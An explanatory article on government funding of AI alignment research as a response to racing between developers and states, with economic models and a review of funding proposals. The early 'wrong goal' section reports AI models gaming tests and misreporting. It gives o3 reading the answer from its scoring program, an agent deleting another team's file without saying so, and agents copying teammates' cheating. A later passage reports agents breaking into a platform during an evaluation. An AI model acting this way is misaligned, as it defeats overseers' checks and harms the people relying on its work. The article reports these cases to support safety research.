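# Global public funding of AI alignment research as a response to the AI race

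## What is publicly funded global alignment research?

Publicly funded global alignment research is government-funded work that aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend, with results that people in many countries can use. Some of it already exists. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) notes that foundations, governments and AI companies all pay for alignment research. The proposal is for governments to jointly fund much more of it.

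Supporters hope that more research will produce better methods for building AI systems that do what people want. They also hope it might calm the competition between the companies and states trying to build the most capable AI. The research could produce better methods without calming the competition.

### A system with the wrong goal

Alignment, which some writers call goal alignment, means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. A very capable system can still be misaligned. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an example. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. A scoring program would time o3's code and compare its output with a known correct answer. o3's code found that answer in the scoring program and returned it without computing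 anything. It also switched off the mechanism that made the timing accurate, so it appeared to take almost no time.

Misunderstanding the user's intention does not explain this cheating. When METR asked o3 whether its plan fitted the user's intention, it answered no all ten times. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect on how often it cheated.

Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking, and it probably arises from training. Developers give a model automatically scored tasks and strengthen whatever behaviour scores well. They want a working program, but the score is only a stand-in for that, so training strengthens tricks that raise the score just as it strengthens real solutions.

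METR judged the cheating it saw fairly harmless, mainly because it was easy to spot. Cheating is more worrying when more capable systems do work that people struggle to check. Penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it, which is the obvious fix, may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses, so alignment requires research and not just fixes for individual bugs.

Models released since then vary enormously in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.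 Agents with low rates may still cheat more when they work in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six leading models, in which agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. Among those that saw the cheating accepted, 94% cheated too.

Whether such systems have goals in the way people do is an open question. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, points out that most alignment research therefore focuses on behaviour. Here, "goal" loosely means whatever a system's behaviour consistently works towards.

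### What budgets mix with alignment

Governments tend to announce money for "AI safety" or "AI security", labels that cover several kinds of work. In the o3 example, model testing measures how often the model cheats, while alignment research tries to produce a model that doesn't. Cybersecurity keeps intruders from stealing or tampering with the model, and protects other computers from attacks that AI makes easier. Misuse prevention stops a customer from getting the model's help with, say, a biological weapon, where the problem is that the model may do exactly what its user asks.

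In Gray Swan's tracker, an attempt to get help with chemical weapons from Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon had a 5.7% chance of breaking the model's safeguards, and an attempt involving biological weapons had a 6.2% chance. The model also cheated on ordinary tasks in 8.0% of runs. The weapons figures are about misuse and the cheating figure is about alignment, but all three are test results, so a government that paid for the whole tracker would learn something about alignment failures without funding any alignment research.

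Alignment research overlaps in places with other safety research. Casper and Mindermann divide safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems once they exist, and preparing society for failures. Alignment belongs mostly to development, but it also involves assessment, because researchers need tests to know whether an alignment method has worked. A method that makes a model refuse dangerous requests both serves its developer's intentions and prevents misuse. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) instead group risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. Under that scheme, alignment research mainly addresses malfunctions, which include loss of human control over an AI system.

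Alignment also overlaps with ordinary product development, because a chatbot that follows instructions sells better than one that doesn't. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) therefore advises governments to support specifically the alignment work that reduces the risk of accidents or misuse. Otherwise public money could pay for work that companies would have done anyway.

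### The race

A frontier developer is a company or state project building the most capable AI systems of its time. It needs a lot of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have announced plans to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres. Few organisations can spend on that scale, so there are few frontier developers, and they watch each other closely.

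Race dynamics are the pressure on competing developers or states to move faster and take more risk because arriving first brings an advantage. Suppose one company cuts a month of safety testing to release a model sooner. Its rivals can keep testing and fall behind, or they can cut a month as well. If everyone cuts, the companies finish in much the same order, each having done less testing than it wanted. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this as a collective action problem, which no company can fix by behaving well on its own. OpenAI acknowledged this danger in its charter, writing that it was concerned about late-stage development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025).

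States compete in AI for military and economic power. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race between states, presumably the United States and China, would leave less time for alignment work and draw resources away from it. It would also encourage secrecy and make it much harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research, which is a problem for anyone who proposes joint research as a remedy. Officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative seemed to be falling behind.

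The two races also differ in who can stop them. A government can impose the same testing rules on every company in its territory, but no authority can impose rules on all governments. The races are still connected. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, includes both companies and "state-like actors" in its definition of competitive dynamics. One participant described how competition between companies increases lobbying for deregulation, which weakens the rules that could restrain those companies.

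### From public money to a slower race

The argument that public money for alignment research would ease the race has four steps:

1. Governments pay for alignment research.
2. Researchers produce alignment knowledge and share it.
3. Frontier developers adopt it.
4. The incentive to race falls.

The forum post *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* describes a version of the idea in which states publish their alignment methods, including code, training procedures and evaluations, but keep secret the work that makes their systems more powerful. On this view, a state gives up a small part of its lead and greatly reduces the risk that somebody, possibly its rival, loses control of an AI system.

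The link between the third step and the fourth is the least obvious. The usual argument is that caution would slow developers down less. If making a system safe takes two weeks instead of six months, a developer loses less of its lead by doing the work and has less reason to suspect that a rival will skip it.

Each step can fail separately. Governments may not pay for alignment research, or they may pay for testing and cyber defence and call it alignment. On the first risk, Wulfsohn (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, observes that no world government exists to make countries contribute to things that benefit everyone, so each may wait for the others. A global public good benefits people in all countries, whether or not they paid, and one person's use leaves no less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) discusses AI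 safety in those terms.

Money may also fail to produce the right knowledge. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out, and then disputes, a case for racing that includes the claim that progress in alignment depends on progress at the frontier. Researchers need powerful systems to study, the argument goes, and the systems can increasingly do some of the research. If that is right, a well-funded university group without access to the newest models could spend years on problems that no longer matter. Another difficulty is that some alignment research is dual-use, meaning that it also makes AI systems more capable or more useful to a rival. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is a disputed case, and *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* finds no accepted way to tell which interpretability work favours safety.

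Casper and Mindermann say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. This is fairly direct evidence that publishing a technique does not get developers to use it. Differences in cheating rates between models are weaker evidence for the same point. Faisal reports that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Other developers may not know how to achieve such low rates, or they may know how but not have put in the effort. Shared research would help with the first problem but do little about the second.

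Finally, every developer could adopt the new methods and still race just as hard, because the rewards for arriving first would remain. A developer that trusts its safety methods might even speed up.

As an illustration, suppose each step has a 70% chance of success if the previous one succeeded. The chance of getting useful shared knowledge is then 49%, the chance that developers use it is about 34%, and the chance that the race slows is about 24%. Nobody knows the real figures, and they may differ between steps. Such a programme would be a poor reason to expect less racing, but even if it failed at the last step, it would still have left the world with better-aligned systems, which could easily justify its cost.

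### Who pays and who decides

Research is publicly funded if governments pay for it, and publicly governed if governments direct it, for example by choosing the questions or deciding who may see the results. A state that gives a university a grant and lets the scientists run the project has funded the research without governing it.

Government-led funds can also include private money. The Alignment Project is a grant fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and its backers include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI, a frontier developer, contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the roughly £27 million available in February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That share doesn't show who picks the projects, which depends on the fund's rules.

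"Global" is also ambiguous, since it can describe who pays, who does the research or who may use the results. The Alignment Project has backers from the British, Canadian and Australian governments, and its first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. Yet Canada's contribution of up to $1 million is specifically for Canadian research, according to CIFAR, the research institute that channels the money. A global fund can therefore include money reserved for research in one country. One country could also pay for everything itself and publish the results for anyone to use, or a group of allies could pool their money and keep the results secret.

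Which countries provide the money probably matters little for producing knowledge, so long as capable people get it, but it may matter a lot for the race. A fund that includes only friendly countries can still help a rival by publishing, but it gives the rival no say in the work and no regular contact with the people doing it.

### The instruments

Grants are the simplest instrument. A government pays researchers at universities, non-profits or companies to carry out projects they propose. Existing agencies can award the grants. The blog Cold Takes suggests the US National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which together spend over $10 billion a year. Money alone may not be enough if experiments need large models, so the Alignment Project also offers up to £5 million in cloud computing credits for work that CIFAR describes as beyond typical academic reach.

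A public laboratory employs researchers on government salaries and gives them equipment, which makes it easier for the state to set the agenda and handle secret material.

Governments can pay for results through procurement and prizes. They can refuse to buy AI systems that fall short of an alignment standard, or offer money to whoever solves a stated problem. Prizes can also change the incentives in the race itself. A World Economic Forum (2019) article proposes rewarding an intermediate milestone on the way to a "super-AI" and adding a second prize, so that competing groups have more reason to cooperate and less reason to risk everything on finishing first. These prizes would reward capability, however. An alignment prize would need a test of success that contestants could not game, and the o3 example suggests that such a test is hard to write.

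A spending duty legally requires developers to devote some share of their budget or compute to alignment research. The government pays little, and the developers may keep control of the work. A tax is a similar policy. *Self-Funded Pigovian Matchmaker as a Mechanism for De-Escalating the AGI Race* describes a regulator that helps developers cooperate on resources, taxes them according to how much the cooperation speeds up development, and invests the proceeds in alignment research.

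A joint laboratory is a research institution that several governments fund and govern together, as European states have done for particle physics at CERN since 1954. It requires the most cooperation from rival states, which would have to agree on staff, compute and secrecy before research could begin.

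## Why do competing developers underfund alignment?

Developers have two independent reasons to spend less on alignment than would be best for everyone. Alignment knowledge is a public good, so a developer that pays for it gets only part of the benefit. Developers are also racing each other, so one that takes time for precautions can fall behind, even when the knowledge is free.

### Who gains from a published method

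Suppose an alignment research programme costs 10 and saves each of five developers 4, perhaps because they can skip some trial and error. Together the developers would save 20, twice what the programme costs. But a developer that paid for it alone would lose 6, so none does.

If the five developers split the cost equally, each would pay 2 and come out 2 ahead. Each would do better still if the other four paid 2.5 and it paid nothing, because it would then gain the full 4. Benefiting from a public good while leaving others to pay for it is called free riding. A binding agreement would prevent it, and one is conceivable with only five parties. Agreement is harder when the amount of research can vary. If benefits grow in proportion to spending, an extra dollar returns 40 cents to the developer that spends it and two dollars to the five together. A developer that considers only its own return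 then spends nothing, whatever the others do. Rivalry makes paying even less attractive, because the developer that pays also saves each of its competitors money.

A developer could instead keep the method secret and sell it. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, De Neufville (2021) notes that private and group interests are usually easy to align when a good doesn't run out and its owner can keep others from using it. In the example, a developer that sold licences to its four rivals at 3 each would take in 12 and save 4 itself, making a profit of 6 after the programme's cost of 10. But buyers would want to see the method before paying, and might then be able to copy it. Blomquist and colleagues expect most restrictions on safety knowledge to be temporary, partly because AI researchers have tended to publish openly. Secrecy can also lead developers to duplicate work. If the programme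 saved each developer 12, all five might run it privately and spend 50 in total, although a single programme costing 10 would be enough.

These sums leave out everyone who doesn't build AI. Suppose the programme also lowers, by three percentage points, the chance of an accident that would cost the public 1,000. That adds 30 to its benefit, for a total of 50. Five developers acting as one would pay up to 20, so they would turn the programme down if it cost 35, even though it would leave the world 15 better off. Even perfect cooperation within the industry would therefore leave some worthwhile research for taxpayers to fund.

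Governments face the same problem. A country whose people receive a quarter of the public benefit gains 7.5 from a programme that costs 10. If the accident did twice as much damage, the same country would gain 15 and could sensibly fund the whole programme itself. Blomquist and colleagues discuss such cases using the term "privileged group", meaning actors that gain enough from a public good to supply it whatever others do. Large countries with a lot to lose from an AI accident might qualify.

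### One success or everyone's cooperation

Some global public goods are much easier to supply than others. The economist Scott Barrett, in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007), sorts them by whose effort determines how much of the good everybody gets. Imagine five countries making efforts of 9, 6, 5, 3 and 1:

- With a single-best-effort good, everybody gets 9. In a review of the book, Anomaly (2009) gives the example of a system for deflecting an asteroid, which one country could build for the whole planet.
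- With an aggregate-effort good, everybody gets the sum, 24. Slowing climate change works roughly like this, because what matters is total emissions.
- With a weakest-link good, everybody gets 1. Polio eradication fails if a single country lets the disease persist.

A funder should give extra money to the leading country in the asteroid case and to the country furthest behind in the polio case. Single-best-effort goods are the easiest to supply because one willing country is enough. Anomaly points out that countries still tend to undersupply them, since each leading country would prefer another capable country to pay.

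Finding an alignment method looks like a single-best-effort good, meaning that one team's success would be enough, since everyone else could copy it. Wulfsohn (AI Impacts, 2016) puts the technical problem, taken on its own, in that category, and expects that governments in charge of AI development would probably make a serious attempt at it if they weren't racing. However, a method that works on today's models may fail on their successors, and alignment might advance through hundreds of small results. In that case, total effort would matter more than the best team's effort, though money helps either way.

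If one capable misaligned system could do worldwide harm, the least careful frontier developer's use of alignment methods would determine how safe everyone is. Blomquist and colleagues apply this weakest-link idea to basic safety measures wherever companies develop or deploy AI. That is probably too broad for alignment, because a small company with a weak model matters little, just as Monaco's emissions matter little to the climate in Anomaly's review. Well-aligned systems might also help contain a misaligned one, so safety may not depend entirely on the weakest link. Still, much of the danger would remain if four frontier developers used an alignment method and the fifth ignored it.

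A developer can release a dangerous AI system without being reckless. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the "unilateralist's curse" to AI companies. The curse is that the more well-meaning actors decide independently on imperfect information, the more likely one of them is to do something harmful by mistake. If each of five developers has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases such a system is 41%.

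Barrett's further category, mutual restraint, covers goods that countries supply by not doing something, such as testing nuclear weapons. Holding back in an AI race belongs in this category. His table, which AI Impacts reproduces, lists cost-sharing as necessary for single-best-effort goods that countries provide together. For mutual restraint, it lists enforcement as a challenge but no need for cost-sharing. Public funding therefore suits the discovery of alignment methods, but it does not guarantee that every frontier developer will adopt them.

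### The alignment tax

Research can help by making adoption cheaper. Barrett contrasts the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer, with the Kyoto Protocol, which failed to cut greenhouse gases enough. He attributes Montreal's success to its trade sanctions against countries that stayed out. Anomaly adds that the chemicals destroying the ozone layer had cheap, effective substitutes, while the alternatives to fossil fuels were expensive. Countries found it easier to agree to a switch that cost them little.

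For AI, the equivalent of that price difference is the alignment tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance from making a system aligned. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes these costs without using the term. Testing and research cost money. A delayed developer can lose the advantages of being first, such as early access to scarce talent and to customers who find it costly to switch later. Limits on a product can also make it less useful. For example, a self-driving car may have to drive slowly to be safe.

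Developers pay the alignment tax on every model, but a method has to be discovered only once. Suppose a method costs 10 to discover and 3 to apply to each model. If five developers release four models each, applying it costs them 60 in total. A grant that covers the discovery does not reduce that 60, while further research that halves the cost of application saves 30. Public funders who want developers to adopt alignment methods therefore have reason to fund research that makes known methods cheaper to apply.

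An alignment method that improves the product enough to pay for itself has no net cost, or "alignment tax", and developers will adopt it without being asked. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that when a method does have an alignment tax, the tax gives developers a reason to skip it, which adds to the pressure to race.

### A race in which everyone cuts corners

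Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this pressure into a small mathematical model that later researchers often cite. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and the model works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
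3. A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.
5. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds.

Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains only one point in a contest where capabilities can differ by ten.

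If two teams with µ = 1 and maximum enmity both choose complete safety, without knowing their own or each other's capability, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team then lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 60% and its expected payoff to 0.54, despite the added risk. The other team's payoff falls to about 0.40, so it has a reason to cut its own precautions.

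The cutting stops at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. To find it, suppose one of *n* equally safe teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so it gains ε*se*/µ. Against that, the team was going to win with probability 1/*n* anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

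*s* = µ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. In the example, *s* is 1/2, so the probability of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected payoff is now 0.25, half of what both would have had with complete safety.

The two teams accept this risk because safety would slow them down, even though a disaster would ruin them too. The result therefore doesn't depend on harm to outsiders. It also doesn't depend on a lack of knowledge, because either team could choose complete safety at any time. The effect of research that reduces the slowdown is a question for later models.

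The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster when the example changes one feature at a time:

| Case | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from making its own victory dangerous. But if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, extra teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to take risks.

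Surprisingly, teams are safest in all four cases when they know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks. When all capabilities are public, the leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows, so a close contest is dangerous.

Nobody can measure enmity or µ for real developers, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also has a single finish line and lets each team choose its precautions only once. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. They add that being first is sometimes a disadvantage, since later entrants can learn from the leader's work for free.

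In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continuously adjust their speed in response to each other. A disaster would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can restrain each other without government intervention. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Secrecy does harm in this model because a firm that can hide new capabilities until release can break an informal truce and build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues' result about information is therefore a poor argument for keeping capabilities secret.

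Their result about the number of teams has some support. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, described in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more competitors shifts those resources towards speed. There is also some experimental evidence on racing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead, and participants tended to keep choosing it after both sides had done so. They had much less at stake than a frontier developer, but their behaviour fits the idea that competitors who are behind take more risks.

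### What customers will pay for

Being first is also valuable in the pharmaceutical industry, yet drug companies don't generally race each other to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and the market make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. AI companies face some of the same pressures. A coding agent that deletes a customer's files or lies about finishing a task is a bad product, and a company that sells it may lose customers or be sued. On this view, developers already have good private reasons to pay for alignment.

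Competition can lead businesses to spend more on preventing everyday AI failures. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Competition pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because an agency with fewer accidents can take sales from its rivals. The supplier, however, may spend too little, because its safety work helps every agency but it recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates. Tsoy's analysis covers errors that more training data can reduce and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

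Visible failures also increase the commercial pressure to invest in safety. METR reported that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the forum post *assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, companies have since had much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety and security.

Developers have less commercial reason to fix alignment problems that customers can't see. Customers can't easily inspect a complex model, so they may pay as much for one that only appears aligned as for one that is. If a model cheats in ways that neither its user nor its developer notices, the developer won't lose customers over it. The commercial motive is also weaker for problems that will appear only in systems more capable than today's, because those systems have no customers yet.

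Companies also have too little incentive to prevent very large accidents, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $500 billion builds a system with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $5 billion. The company would therefore lose money by spending $20 billion to remove the danger, even though the world would benefit far more than that. Its managers and staff may care about more than profit, and Askell and colleagues expect such motives mostly to favour caution, but it would be unwise to rely on them in a close race.

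Many companies each contribute a little to some risks. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents divert computing capacity from useful work to earning a meaningless score, much as o3 did in METR's test. This reduces a firm's output, which its owners notice. Diversion across the economy also makes a shared loss more likely, but each investor treats that probability as fixed because one firm's agents barely change it. Pinter finds that people can be better off if all firms shift a little spending from AI capacity to checking what their agents do. The effect may be small at present. When Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, their central estimates implied that the shared risk adds little to diversion.

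Companies have a commercial reason to fix failures that paying customers can see and trace to a supplier. They have much less commercial reason to work on hidden misalignment, problems in future systems, or accidents that mostly harm other people. The forum post therefore exempts ambitious alignment projects from its warning that outside funding may replace company spending.

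## What have governments been asked to fund?

Researchers have asked governments to pay for AI safety research since at least 2015. Their proposals include grants, a laboratory attached to an international regulator, a fixed share of AI research budgets, and global funds. Most are meant to produce more knowledge about making AI safe, and alignment is only part of what they would fund. Researchers who discuss racing in their proposals usually expect something other than this research to slow it, such as regulation, intelligence about rivals, or agreements that countries can verify.

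### Funding instead of regulation

Some early calls for public funding arose from a debate about regulation. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) surveys research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as intelligent as people across many kinds of task. It reports that some researchers wanted a global regulator, while others feared that regulation would sacrifice some of AI's benefits. One of the latter, Nota (2015), recommended more public funding for safety research.

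Research grants don't prohibit anything, which probably made them attractive to people who disliked regulation. Governments can start funding research before anyone agrees on which systems are dangerous. But grants can't stop a developer from ignoring the results.

Baum (2017), another author in the survey, worried that AI researchers would look for ways around regulation, so he preferred measures that make them want to build safe AI. For example, car manufacturers and the military want safe systems, and their funding could steer researchers who want it toward safety. To discourage racing, Baum advised against describing AGI as a race with a winner, because teams that hurry and neglect safety will probably build something very unsafe.

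Governments were already spending heavily on AI. The EU and its industry partners had committed over €3 billion to AI and robotics research, and South Korea and Japan had started large investment programmes, partly in response to China. Yet Everitt and colleagues found almost no policy on AGI. Advocates of safety research were therefore asking for a share of budgets that were growing partly because of international competition.

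### A regulator with its own laboratory

*Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence* (Chidambaram, 2017) proposed a United Nations body to regulate every application of AI. The body would fund "a research lab genuinely dedicated for AI safety research". Most new AI companies were building applications, which Chidambaram took as a sign that safety research offered too few rewards.

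The regulator's money would come from an "AI tax" on profit-making organisations that use AI. Chidambaram does not give a tax rate or a budget for the laboratory. The tax is mainly meant to compensate for jobs that AI replaces, so the laboratory would compete with displaced workers for the revenue. Officials would also have to distinguish AI that replaces workers from AI that helps them. National governments would have to agree to take part.

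Chidambaram's argument about racing supports the regulator, not the laboratory. If one country stops developing autonomous weapons and another continues, the first has to start again or lose its strategic position. The same could happen with other uses of AI, so countries need to act together. Laboratories and companies would register with the regulator, report any method that surpassed human intelligence, and wait for approval before publishing it. If attempts to control a superintelligence failed, the regulator would ban further attempts to build one until safety research produced a solution it approved.

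Chidambaram thinks the regulator could keep the peace only if it were at least as rich as the world's richest country. The UN's peacekeeping budget in 2017 was $7.87 billion, and Chidambaram concedes that any single nation could easily override strong UN rules. A safety laboratory needs much less power, so governments could fund one together without creating the regulator, as later proposals for joint laboratories suggest.

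### Grants through existing agencies

Holden Karnofsky, who writes Cold Takes, suggests that the US National Science Foundation and DARPA fund alignment research. He asks for very little else. He is nervous about most kinds of government involvement in AI now, because nobody knows much about the situations governments will face later. He also thinks governments find it harder than companies to abandon rules and projects that no longer make sense. He first recommends that governments avoid premature action, such as increasing funding for research that makes AI more capable.

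Karnofsky includes alignment grants in his short list of steps that seem worthwhile and "relatively low-downside", and would ideally aim them at the most crucial problems. He chose the two agencies because they have huge budgets and a lot of influence over what researchers work on. He names no sum, but 1% of their combined budgets would be more than $100 million a year.

Grants address his worry about inflexible governments fairly well. When a three-year grant ends, the agency can fund something else. A new regulator or a permanent laboratory is much harder to close.

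Karnofsky also worries about racing, and fears that governments lean much too far towards what he calls the "competition frame", in which people care most about which country or company builds powerful AI first. He contrasts this with the "caution frame", the worry that a furious race could leave everyone worse off. His remedy is for governments to gather intelligence on other countries' AI capabilities, partly to avoid "premature and paranoid racing", rather than to give alignment grants. He expects less racing to help alignment research, since slower development could give researchers more time, but he doesn't claim that the research would reduce racing.

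His advice on intelligence seems to conflict with the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which teams are safest when they know nothing about each other's capabilities. But that model leaves out false alarms, in which a team wrongly believes that a rival is about to win. Good intelligence could prevent a race that starts this way, even if it makes a close race more dangerous.

### A third of the budget

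Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors (2023) asked large technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on safety and ethical use, a share they described as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". *Science* published the final version of their paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in May 2024.

Their reason is that safety research has fallen behind. They cite estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. They argue that training bigger models with more computing power can improve capabilities but isn't enough to solve the open safety problems.

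The request is voluntary, but a government could make the spending mandatory. It would then have to define "safety" and "AI R&D". The paper's list of research problems includes honesty, interpretability and tests of whether a model is aligned, but also reducing bias, testing for dangerous capabilities, and defending against cyberattacks and influence operations. A company could therefore meet the target with hardly any alignment research.

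The effect on racing would depend on how a company reached the target. A company that spends $3 million on safety and $97 million on making its systems more capable could keep its total budget at $100 million and move about $30 million to safety, which would cut capabilities spending by nearly a third. Or it could raise safety spending to $48.5 million and leave capabilities spending alone, which would cost much more and not directly slow its capabilities work. Bengio and colleagues specify the share but not how to reach it. A company that cut capabilities spending while its rivals did not would fall behind them, so it might reasonably want a law that applied to all of them.

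The target is also hard to apply to governments. In July 2026 the US government pledged $5 billion to boost AI in scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). If all of it counted as AI research, a third would be about $1.7 billion. But an official could reasonably exclude the whole sum, because using AI to study proteins is different from developing AI. Kovac also reports that total federal research funding will probably fall in 2027, so safety researchers would be asking for a bigger share of a shrinking total.

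Bengio and colleagues come close to saying that the research would ease the race. They write that without breakthroughs, developers must either risk building unsafe systems or risk "falling behind competitors who are willing to take more risks". They add that if safety remains too difficult, governments will need extreme measures to stop companies from cutting corners. Successful research would presumably make it easier for developers to be cautious and allow milder rules, but Bengio and colleagues don't claim that it would make developers slow down. They want government institutions that can arrange international agreements to deal with racing between countries. They also want licences for exceptionally capable systems, legal liability, and rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities.

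Governments have been asked to fund prizes and advance market commitments as well as grants. In an advance market commitment, a funder promises to buy a product that meets certain requirements if somebody develops it. For both prizes and commitments, the hard part is writing a test of success that a misaligned model can't pass.

### Global funds

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists from around the world. Their third meeting, in Venice on 6–8 September 2024, produced the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which called for "a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds" that would grow to "a significant fraction of global AI research and development expenditures".

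The participants didn't say what fraction would be significant. Even 1% of $100 billion would be $1 billion a year, many times the size of the British-led Alignment Project. They wanted states, philanthropists, companies and experts to make the research possible. They also wanted it to take place globally, with money from "a wide range of governments and philanthropists", to keep it independent. A researcher who depends on one government or company may hesitate to publish results that embarrass that funder.

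The funds would pay for basic safety research and for verification, which means checking whether claims about AI systems are true. At first, governments would check the test results and safeguards that developers report. Later, they might check each other's claims, for example about large training runs. The methods could include independent audits, software that records what a system has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips.

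The IDAIS statement's strongest claim about racing is that trusted verification has made international agreements possible before, despite political tensions, and could do so again. Suppose two countries would each limit the size of their training runs if they could be sure the other was doing the same, but neither wants inspectors to see its secrets. A chip that could prove the size of a training run without revealing anything else about it would let them make a deal.

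This argument doesn't depend on alignment becoming cheaper. The statement doesn't set how much money should go to verification and how much to alignment, so the people running each fund would decide. A fund could help slow the race by spending everything on verification, while producing little alignment knowledge. Spending everything on alignment could leave countries unable to check each other's promises.

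IDAIS also asks governments to treat AI safety as "a cooperative area of academic and technical activity", separate from their competition over AI capabilities. This is a modest request, since countries could accept it without ending the AI race.

The Venice statement and the one-third target came from overlapping groups, so they are not independent endorsements of public funding. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), lists seven scientists and governance experts who took part in or convened the meeting, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and all seven had also co-written the earlier paper. One of them, Ya-Qin Zhang, said that many governments, including China's, had consulted IDAIS statements when making policy. This suggests that the dialogues had some influence, but not that governments accepted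 the request for money.

Governments announced some shared research money soon afterwards. Ahead of its first meeting, in San Francisco, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images and audio, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This was much narrower than what the scientists in Venice had asked for. NIST also wrote that the network would "drive alignment", but it meant agreement between countries, so "alignment" in a government announcement does not always refer to AI alignment research.

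### Proposals in 2026

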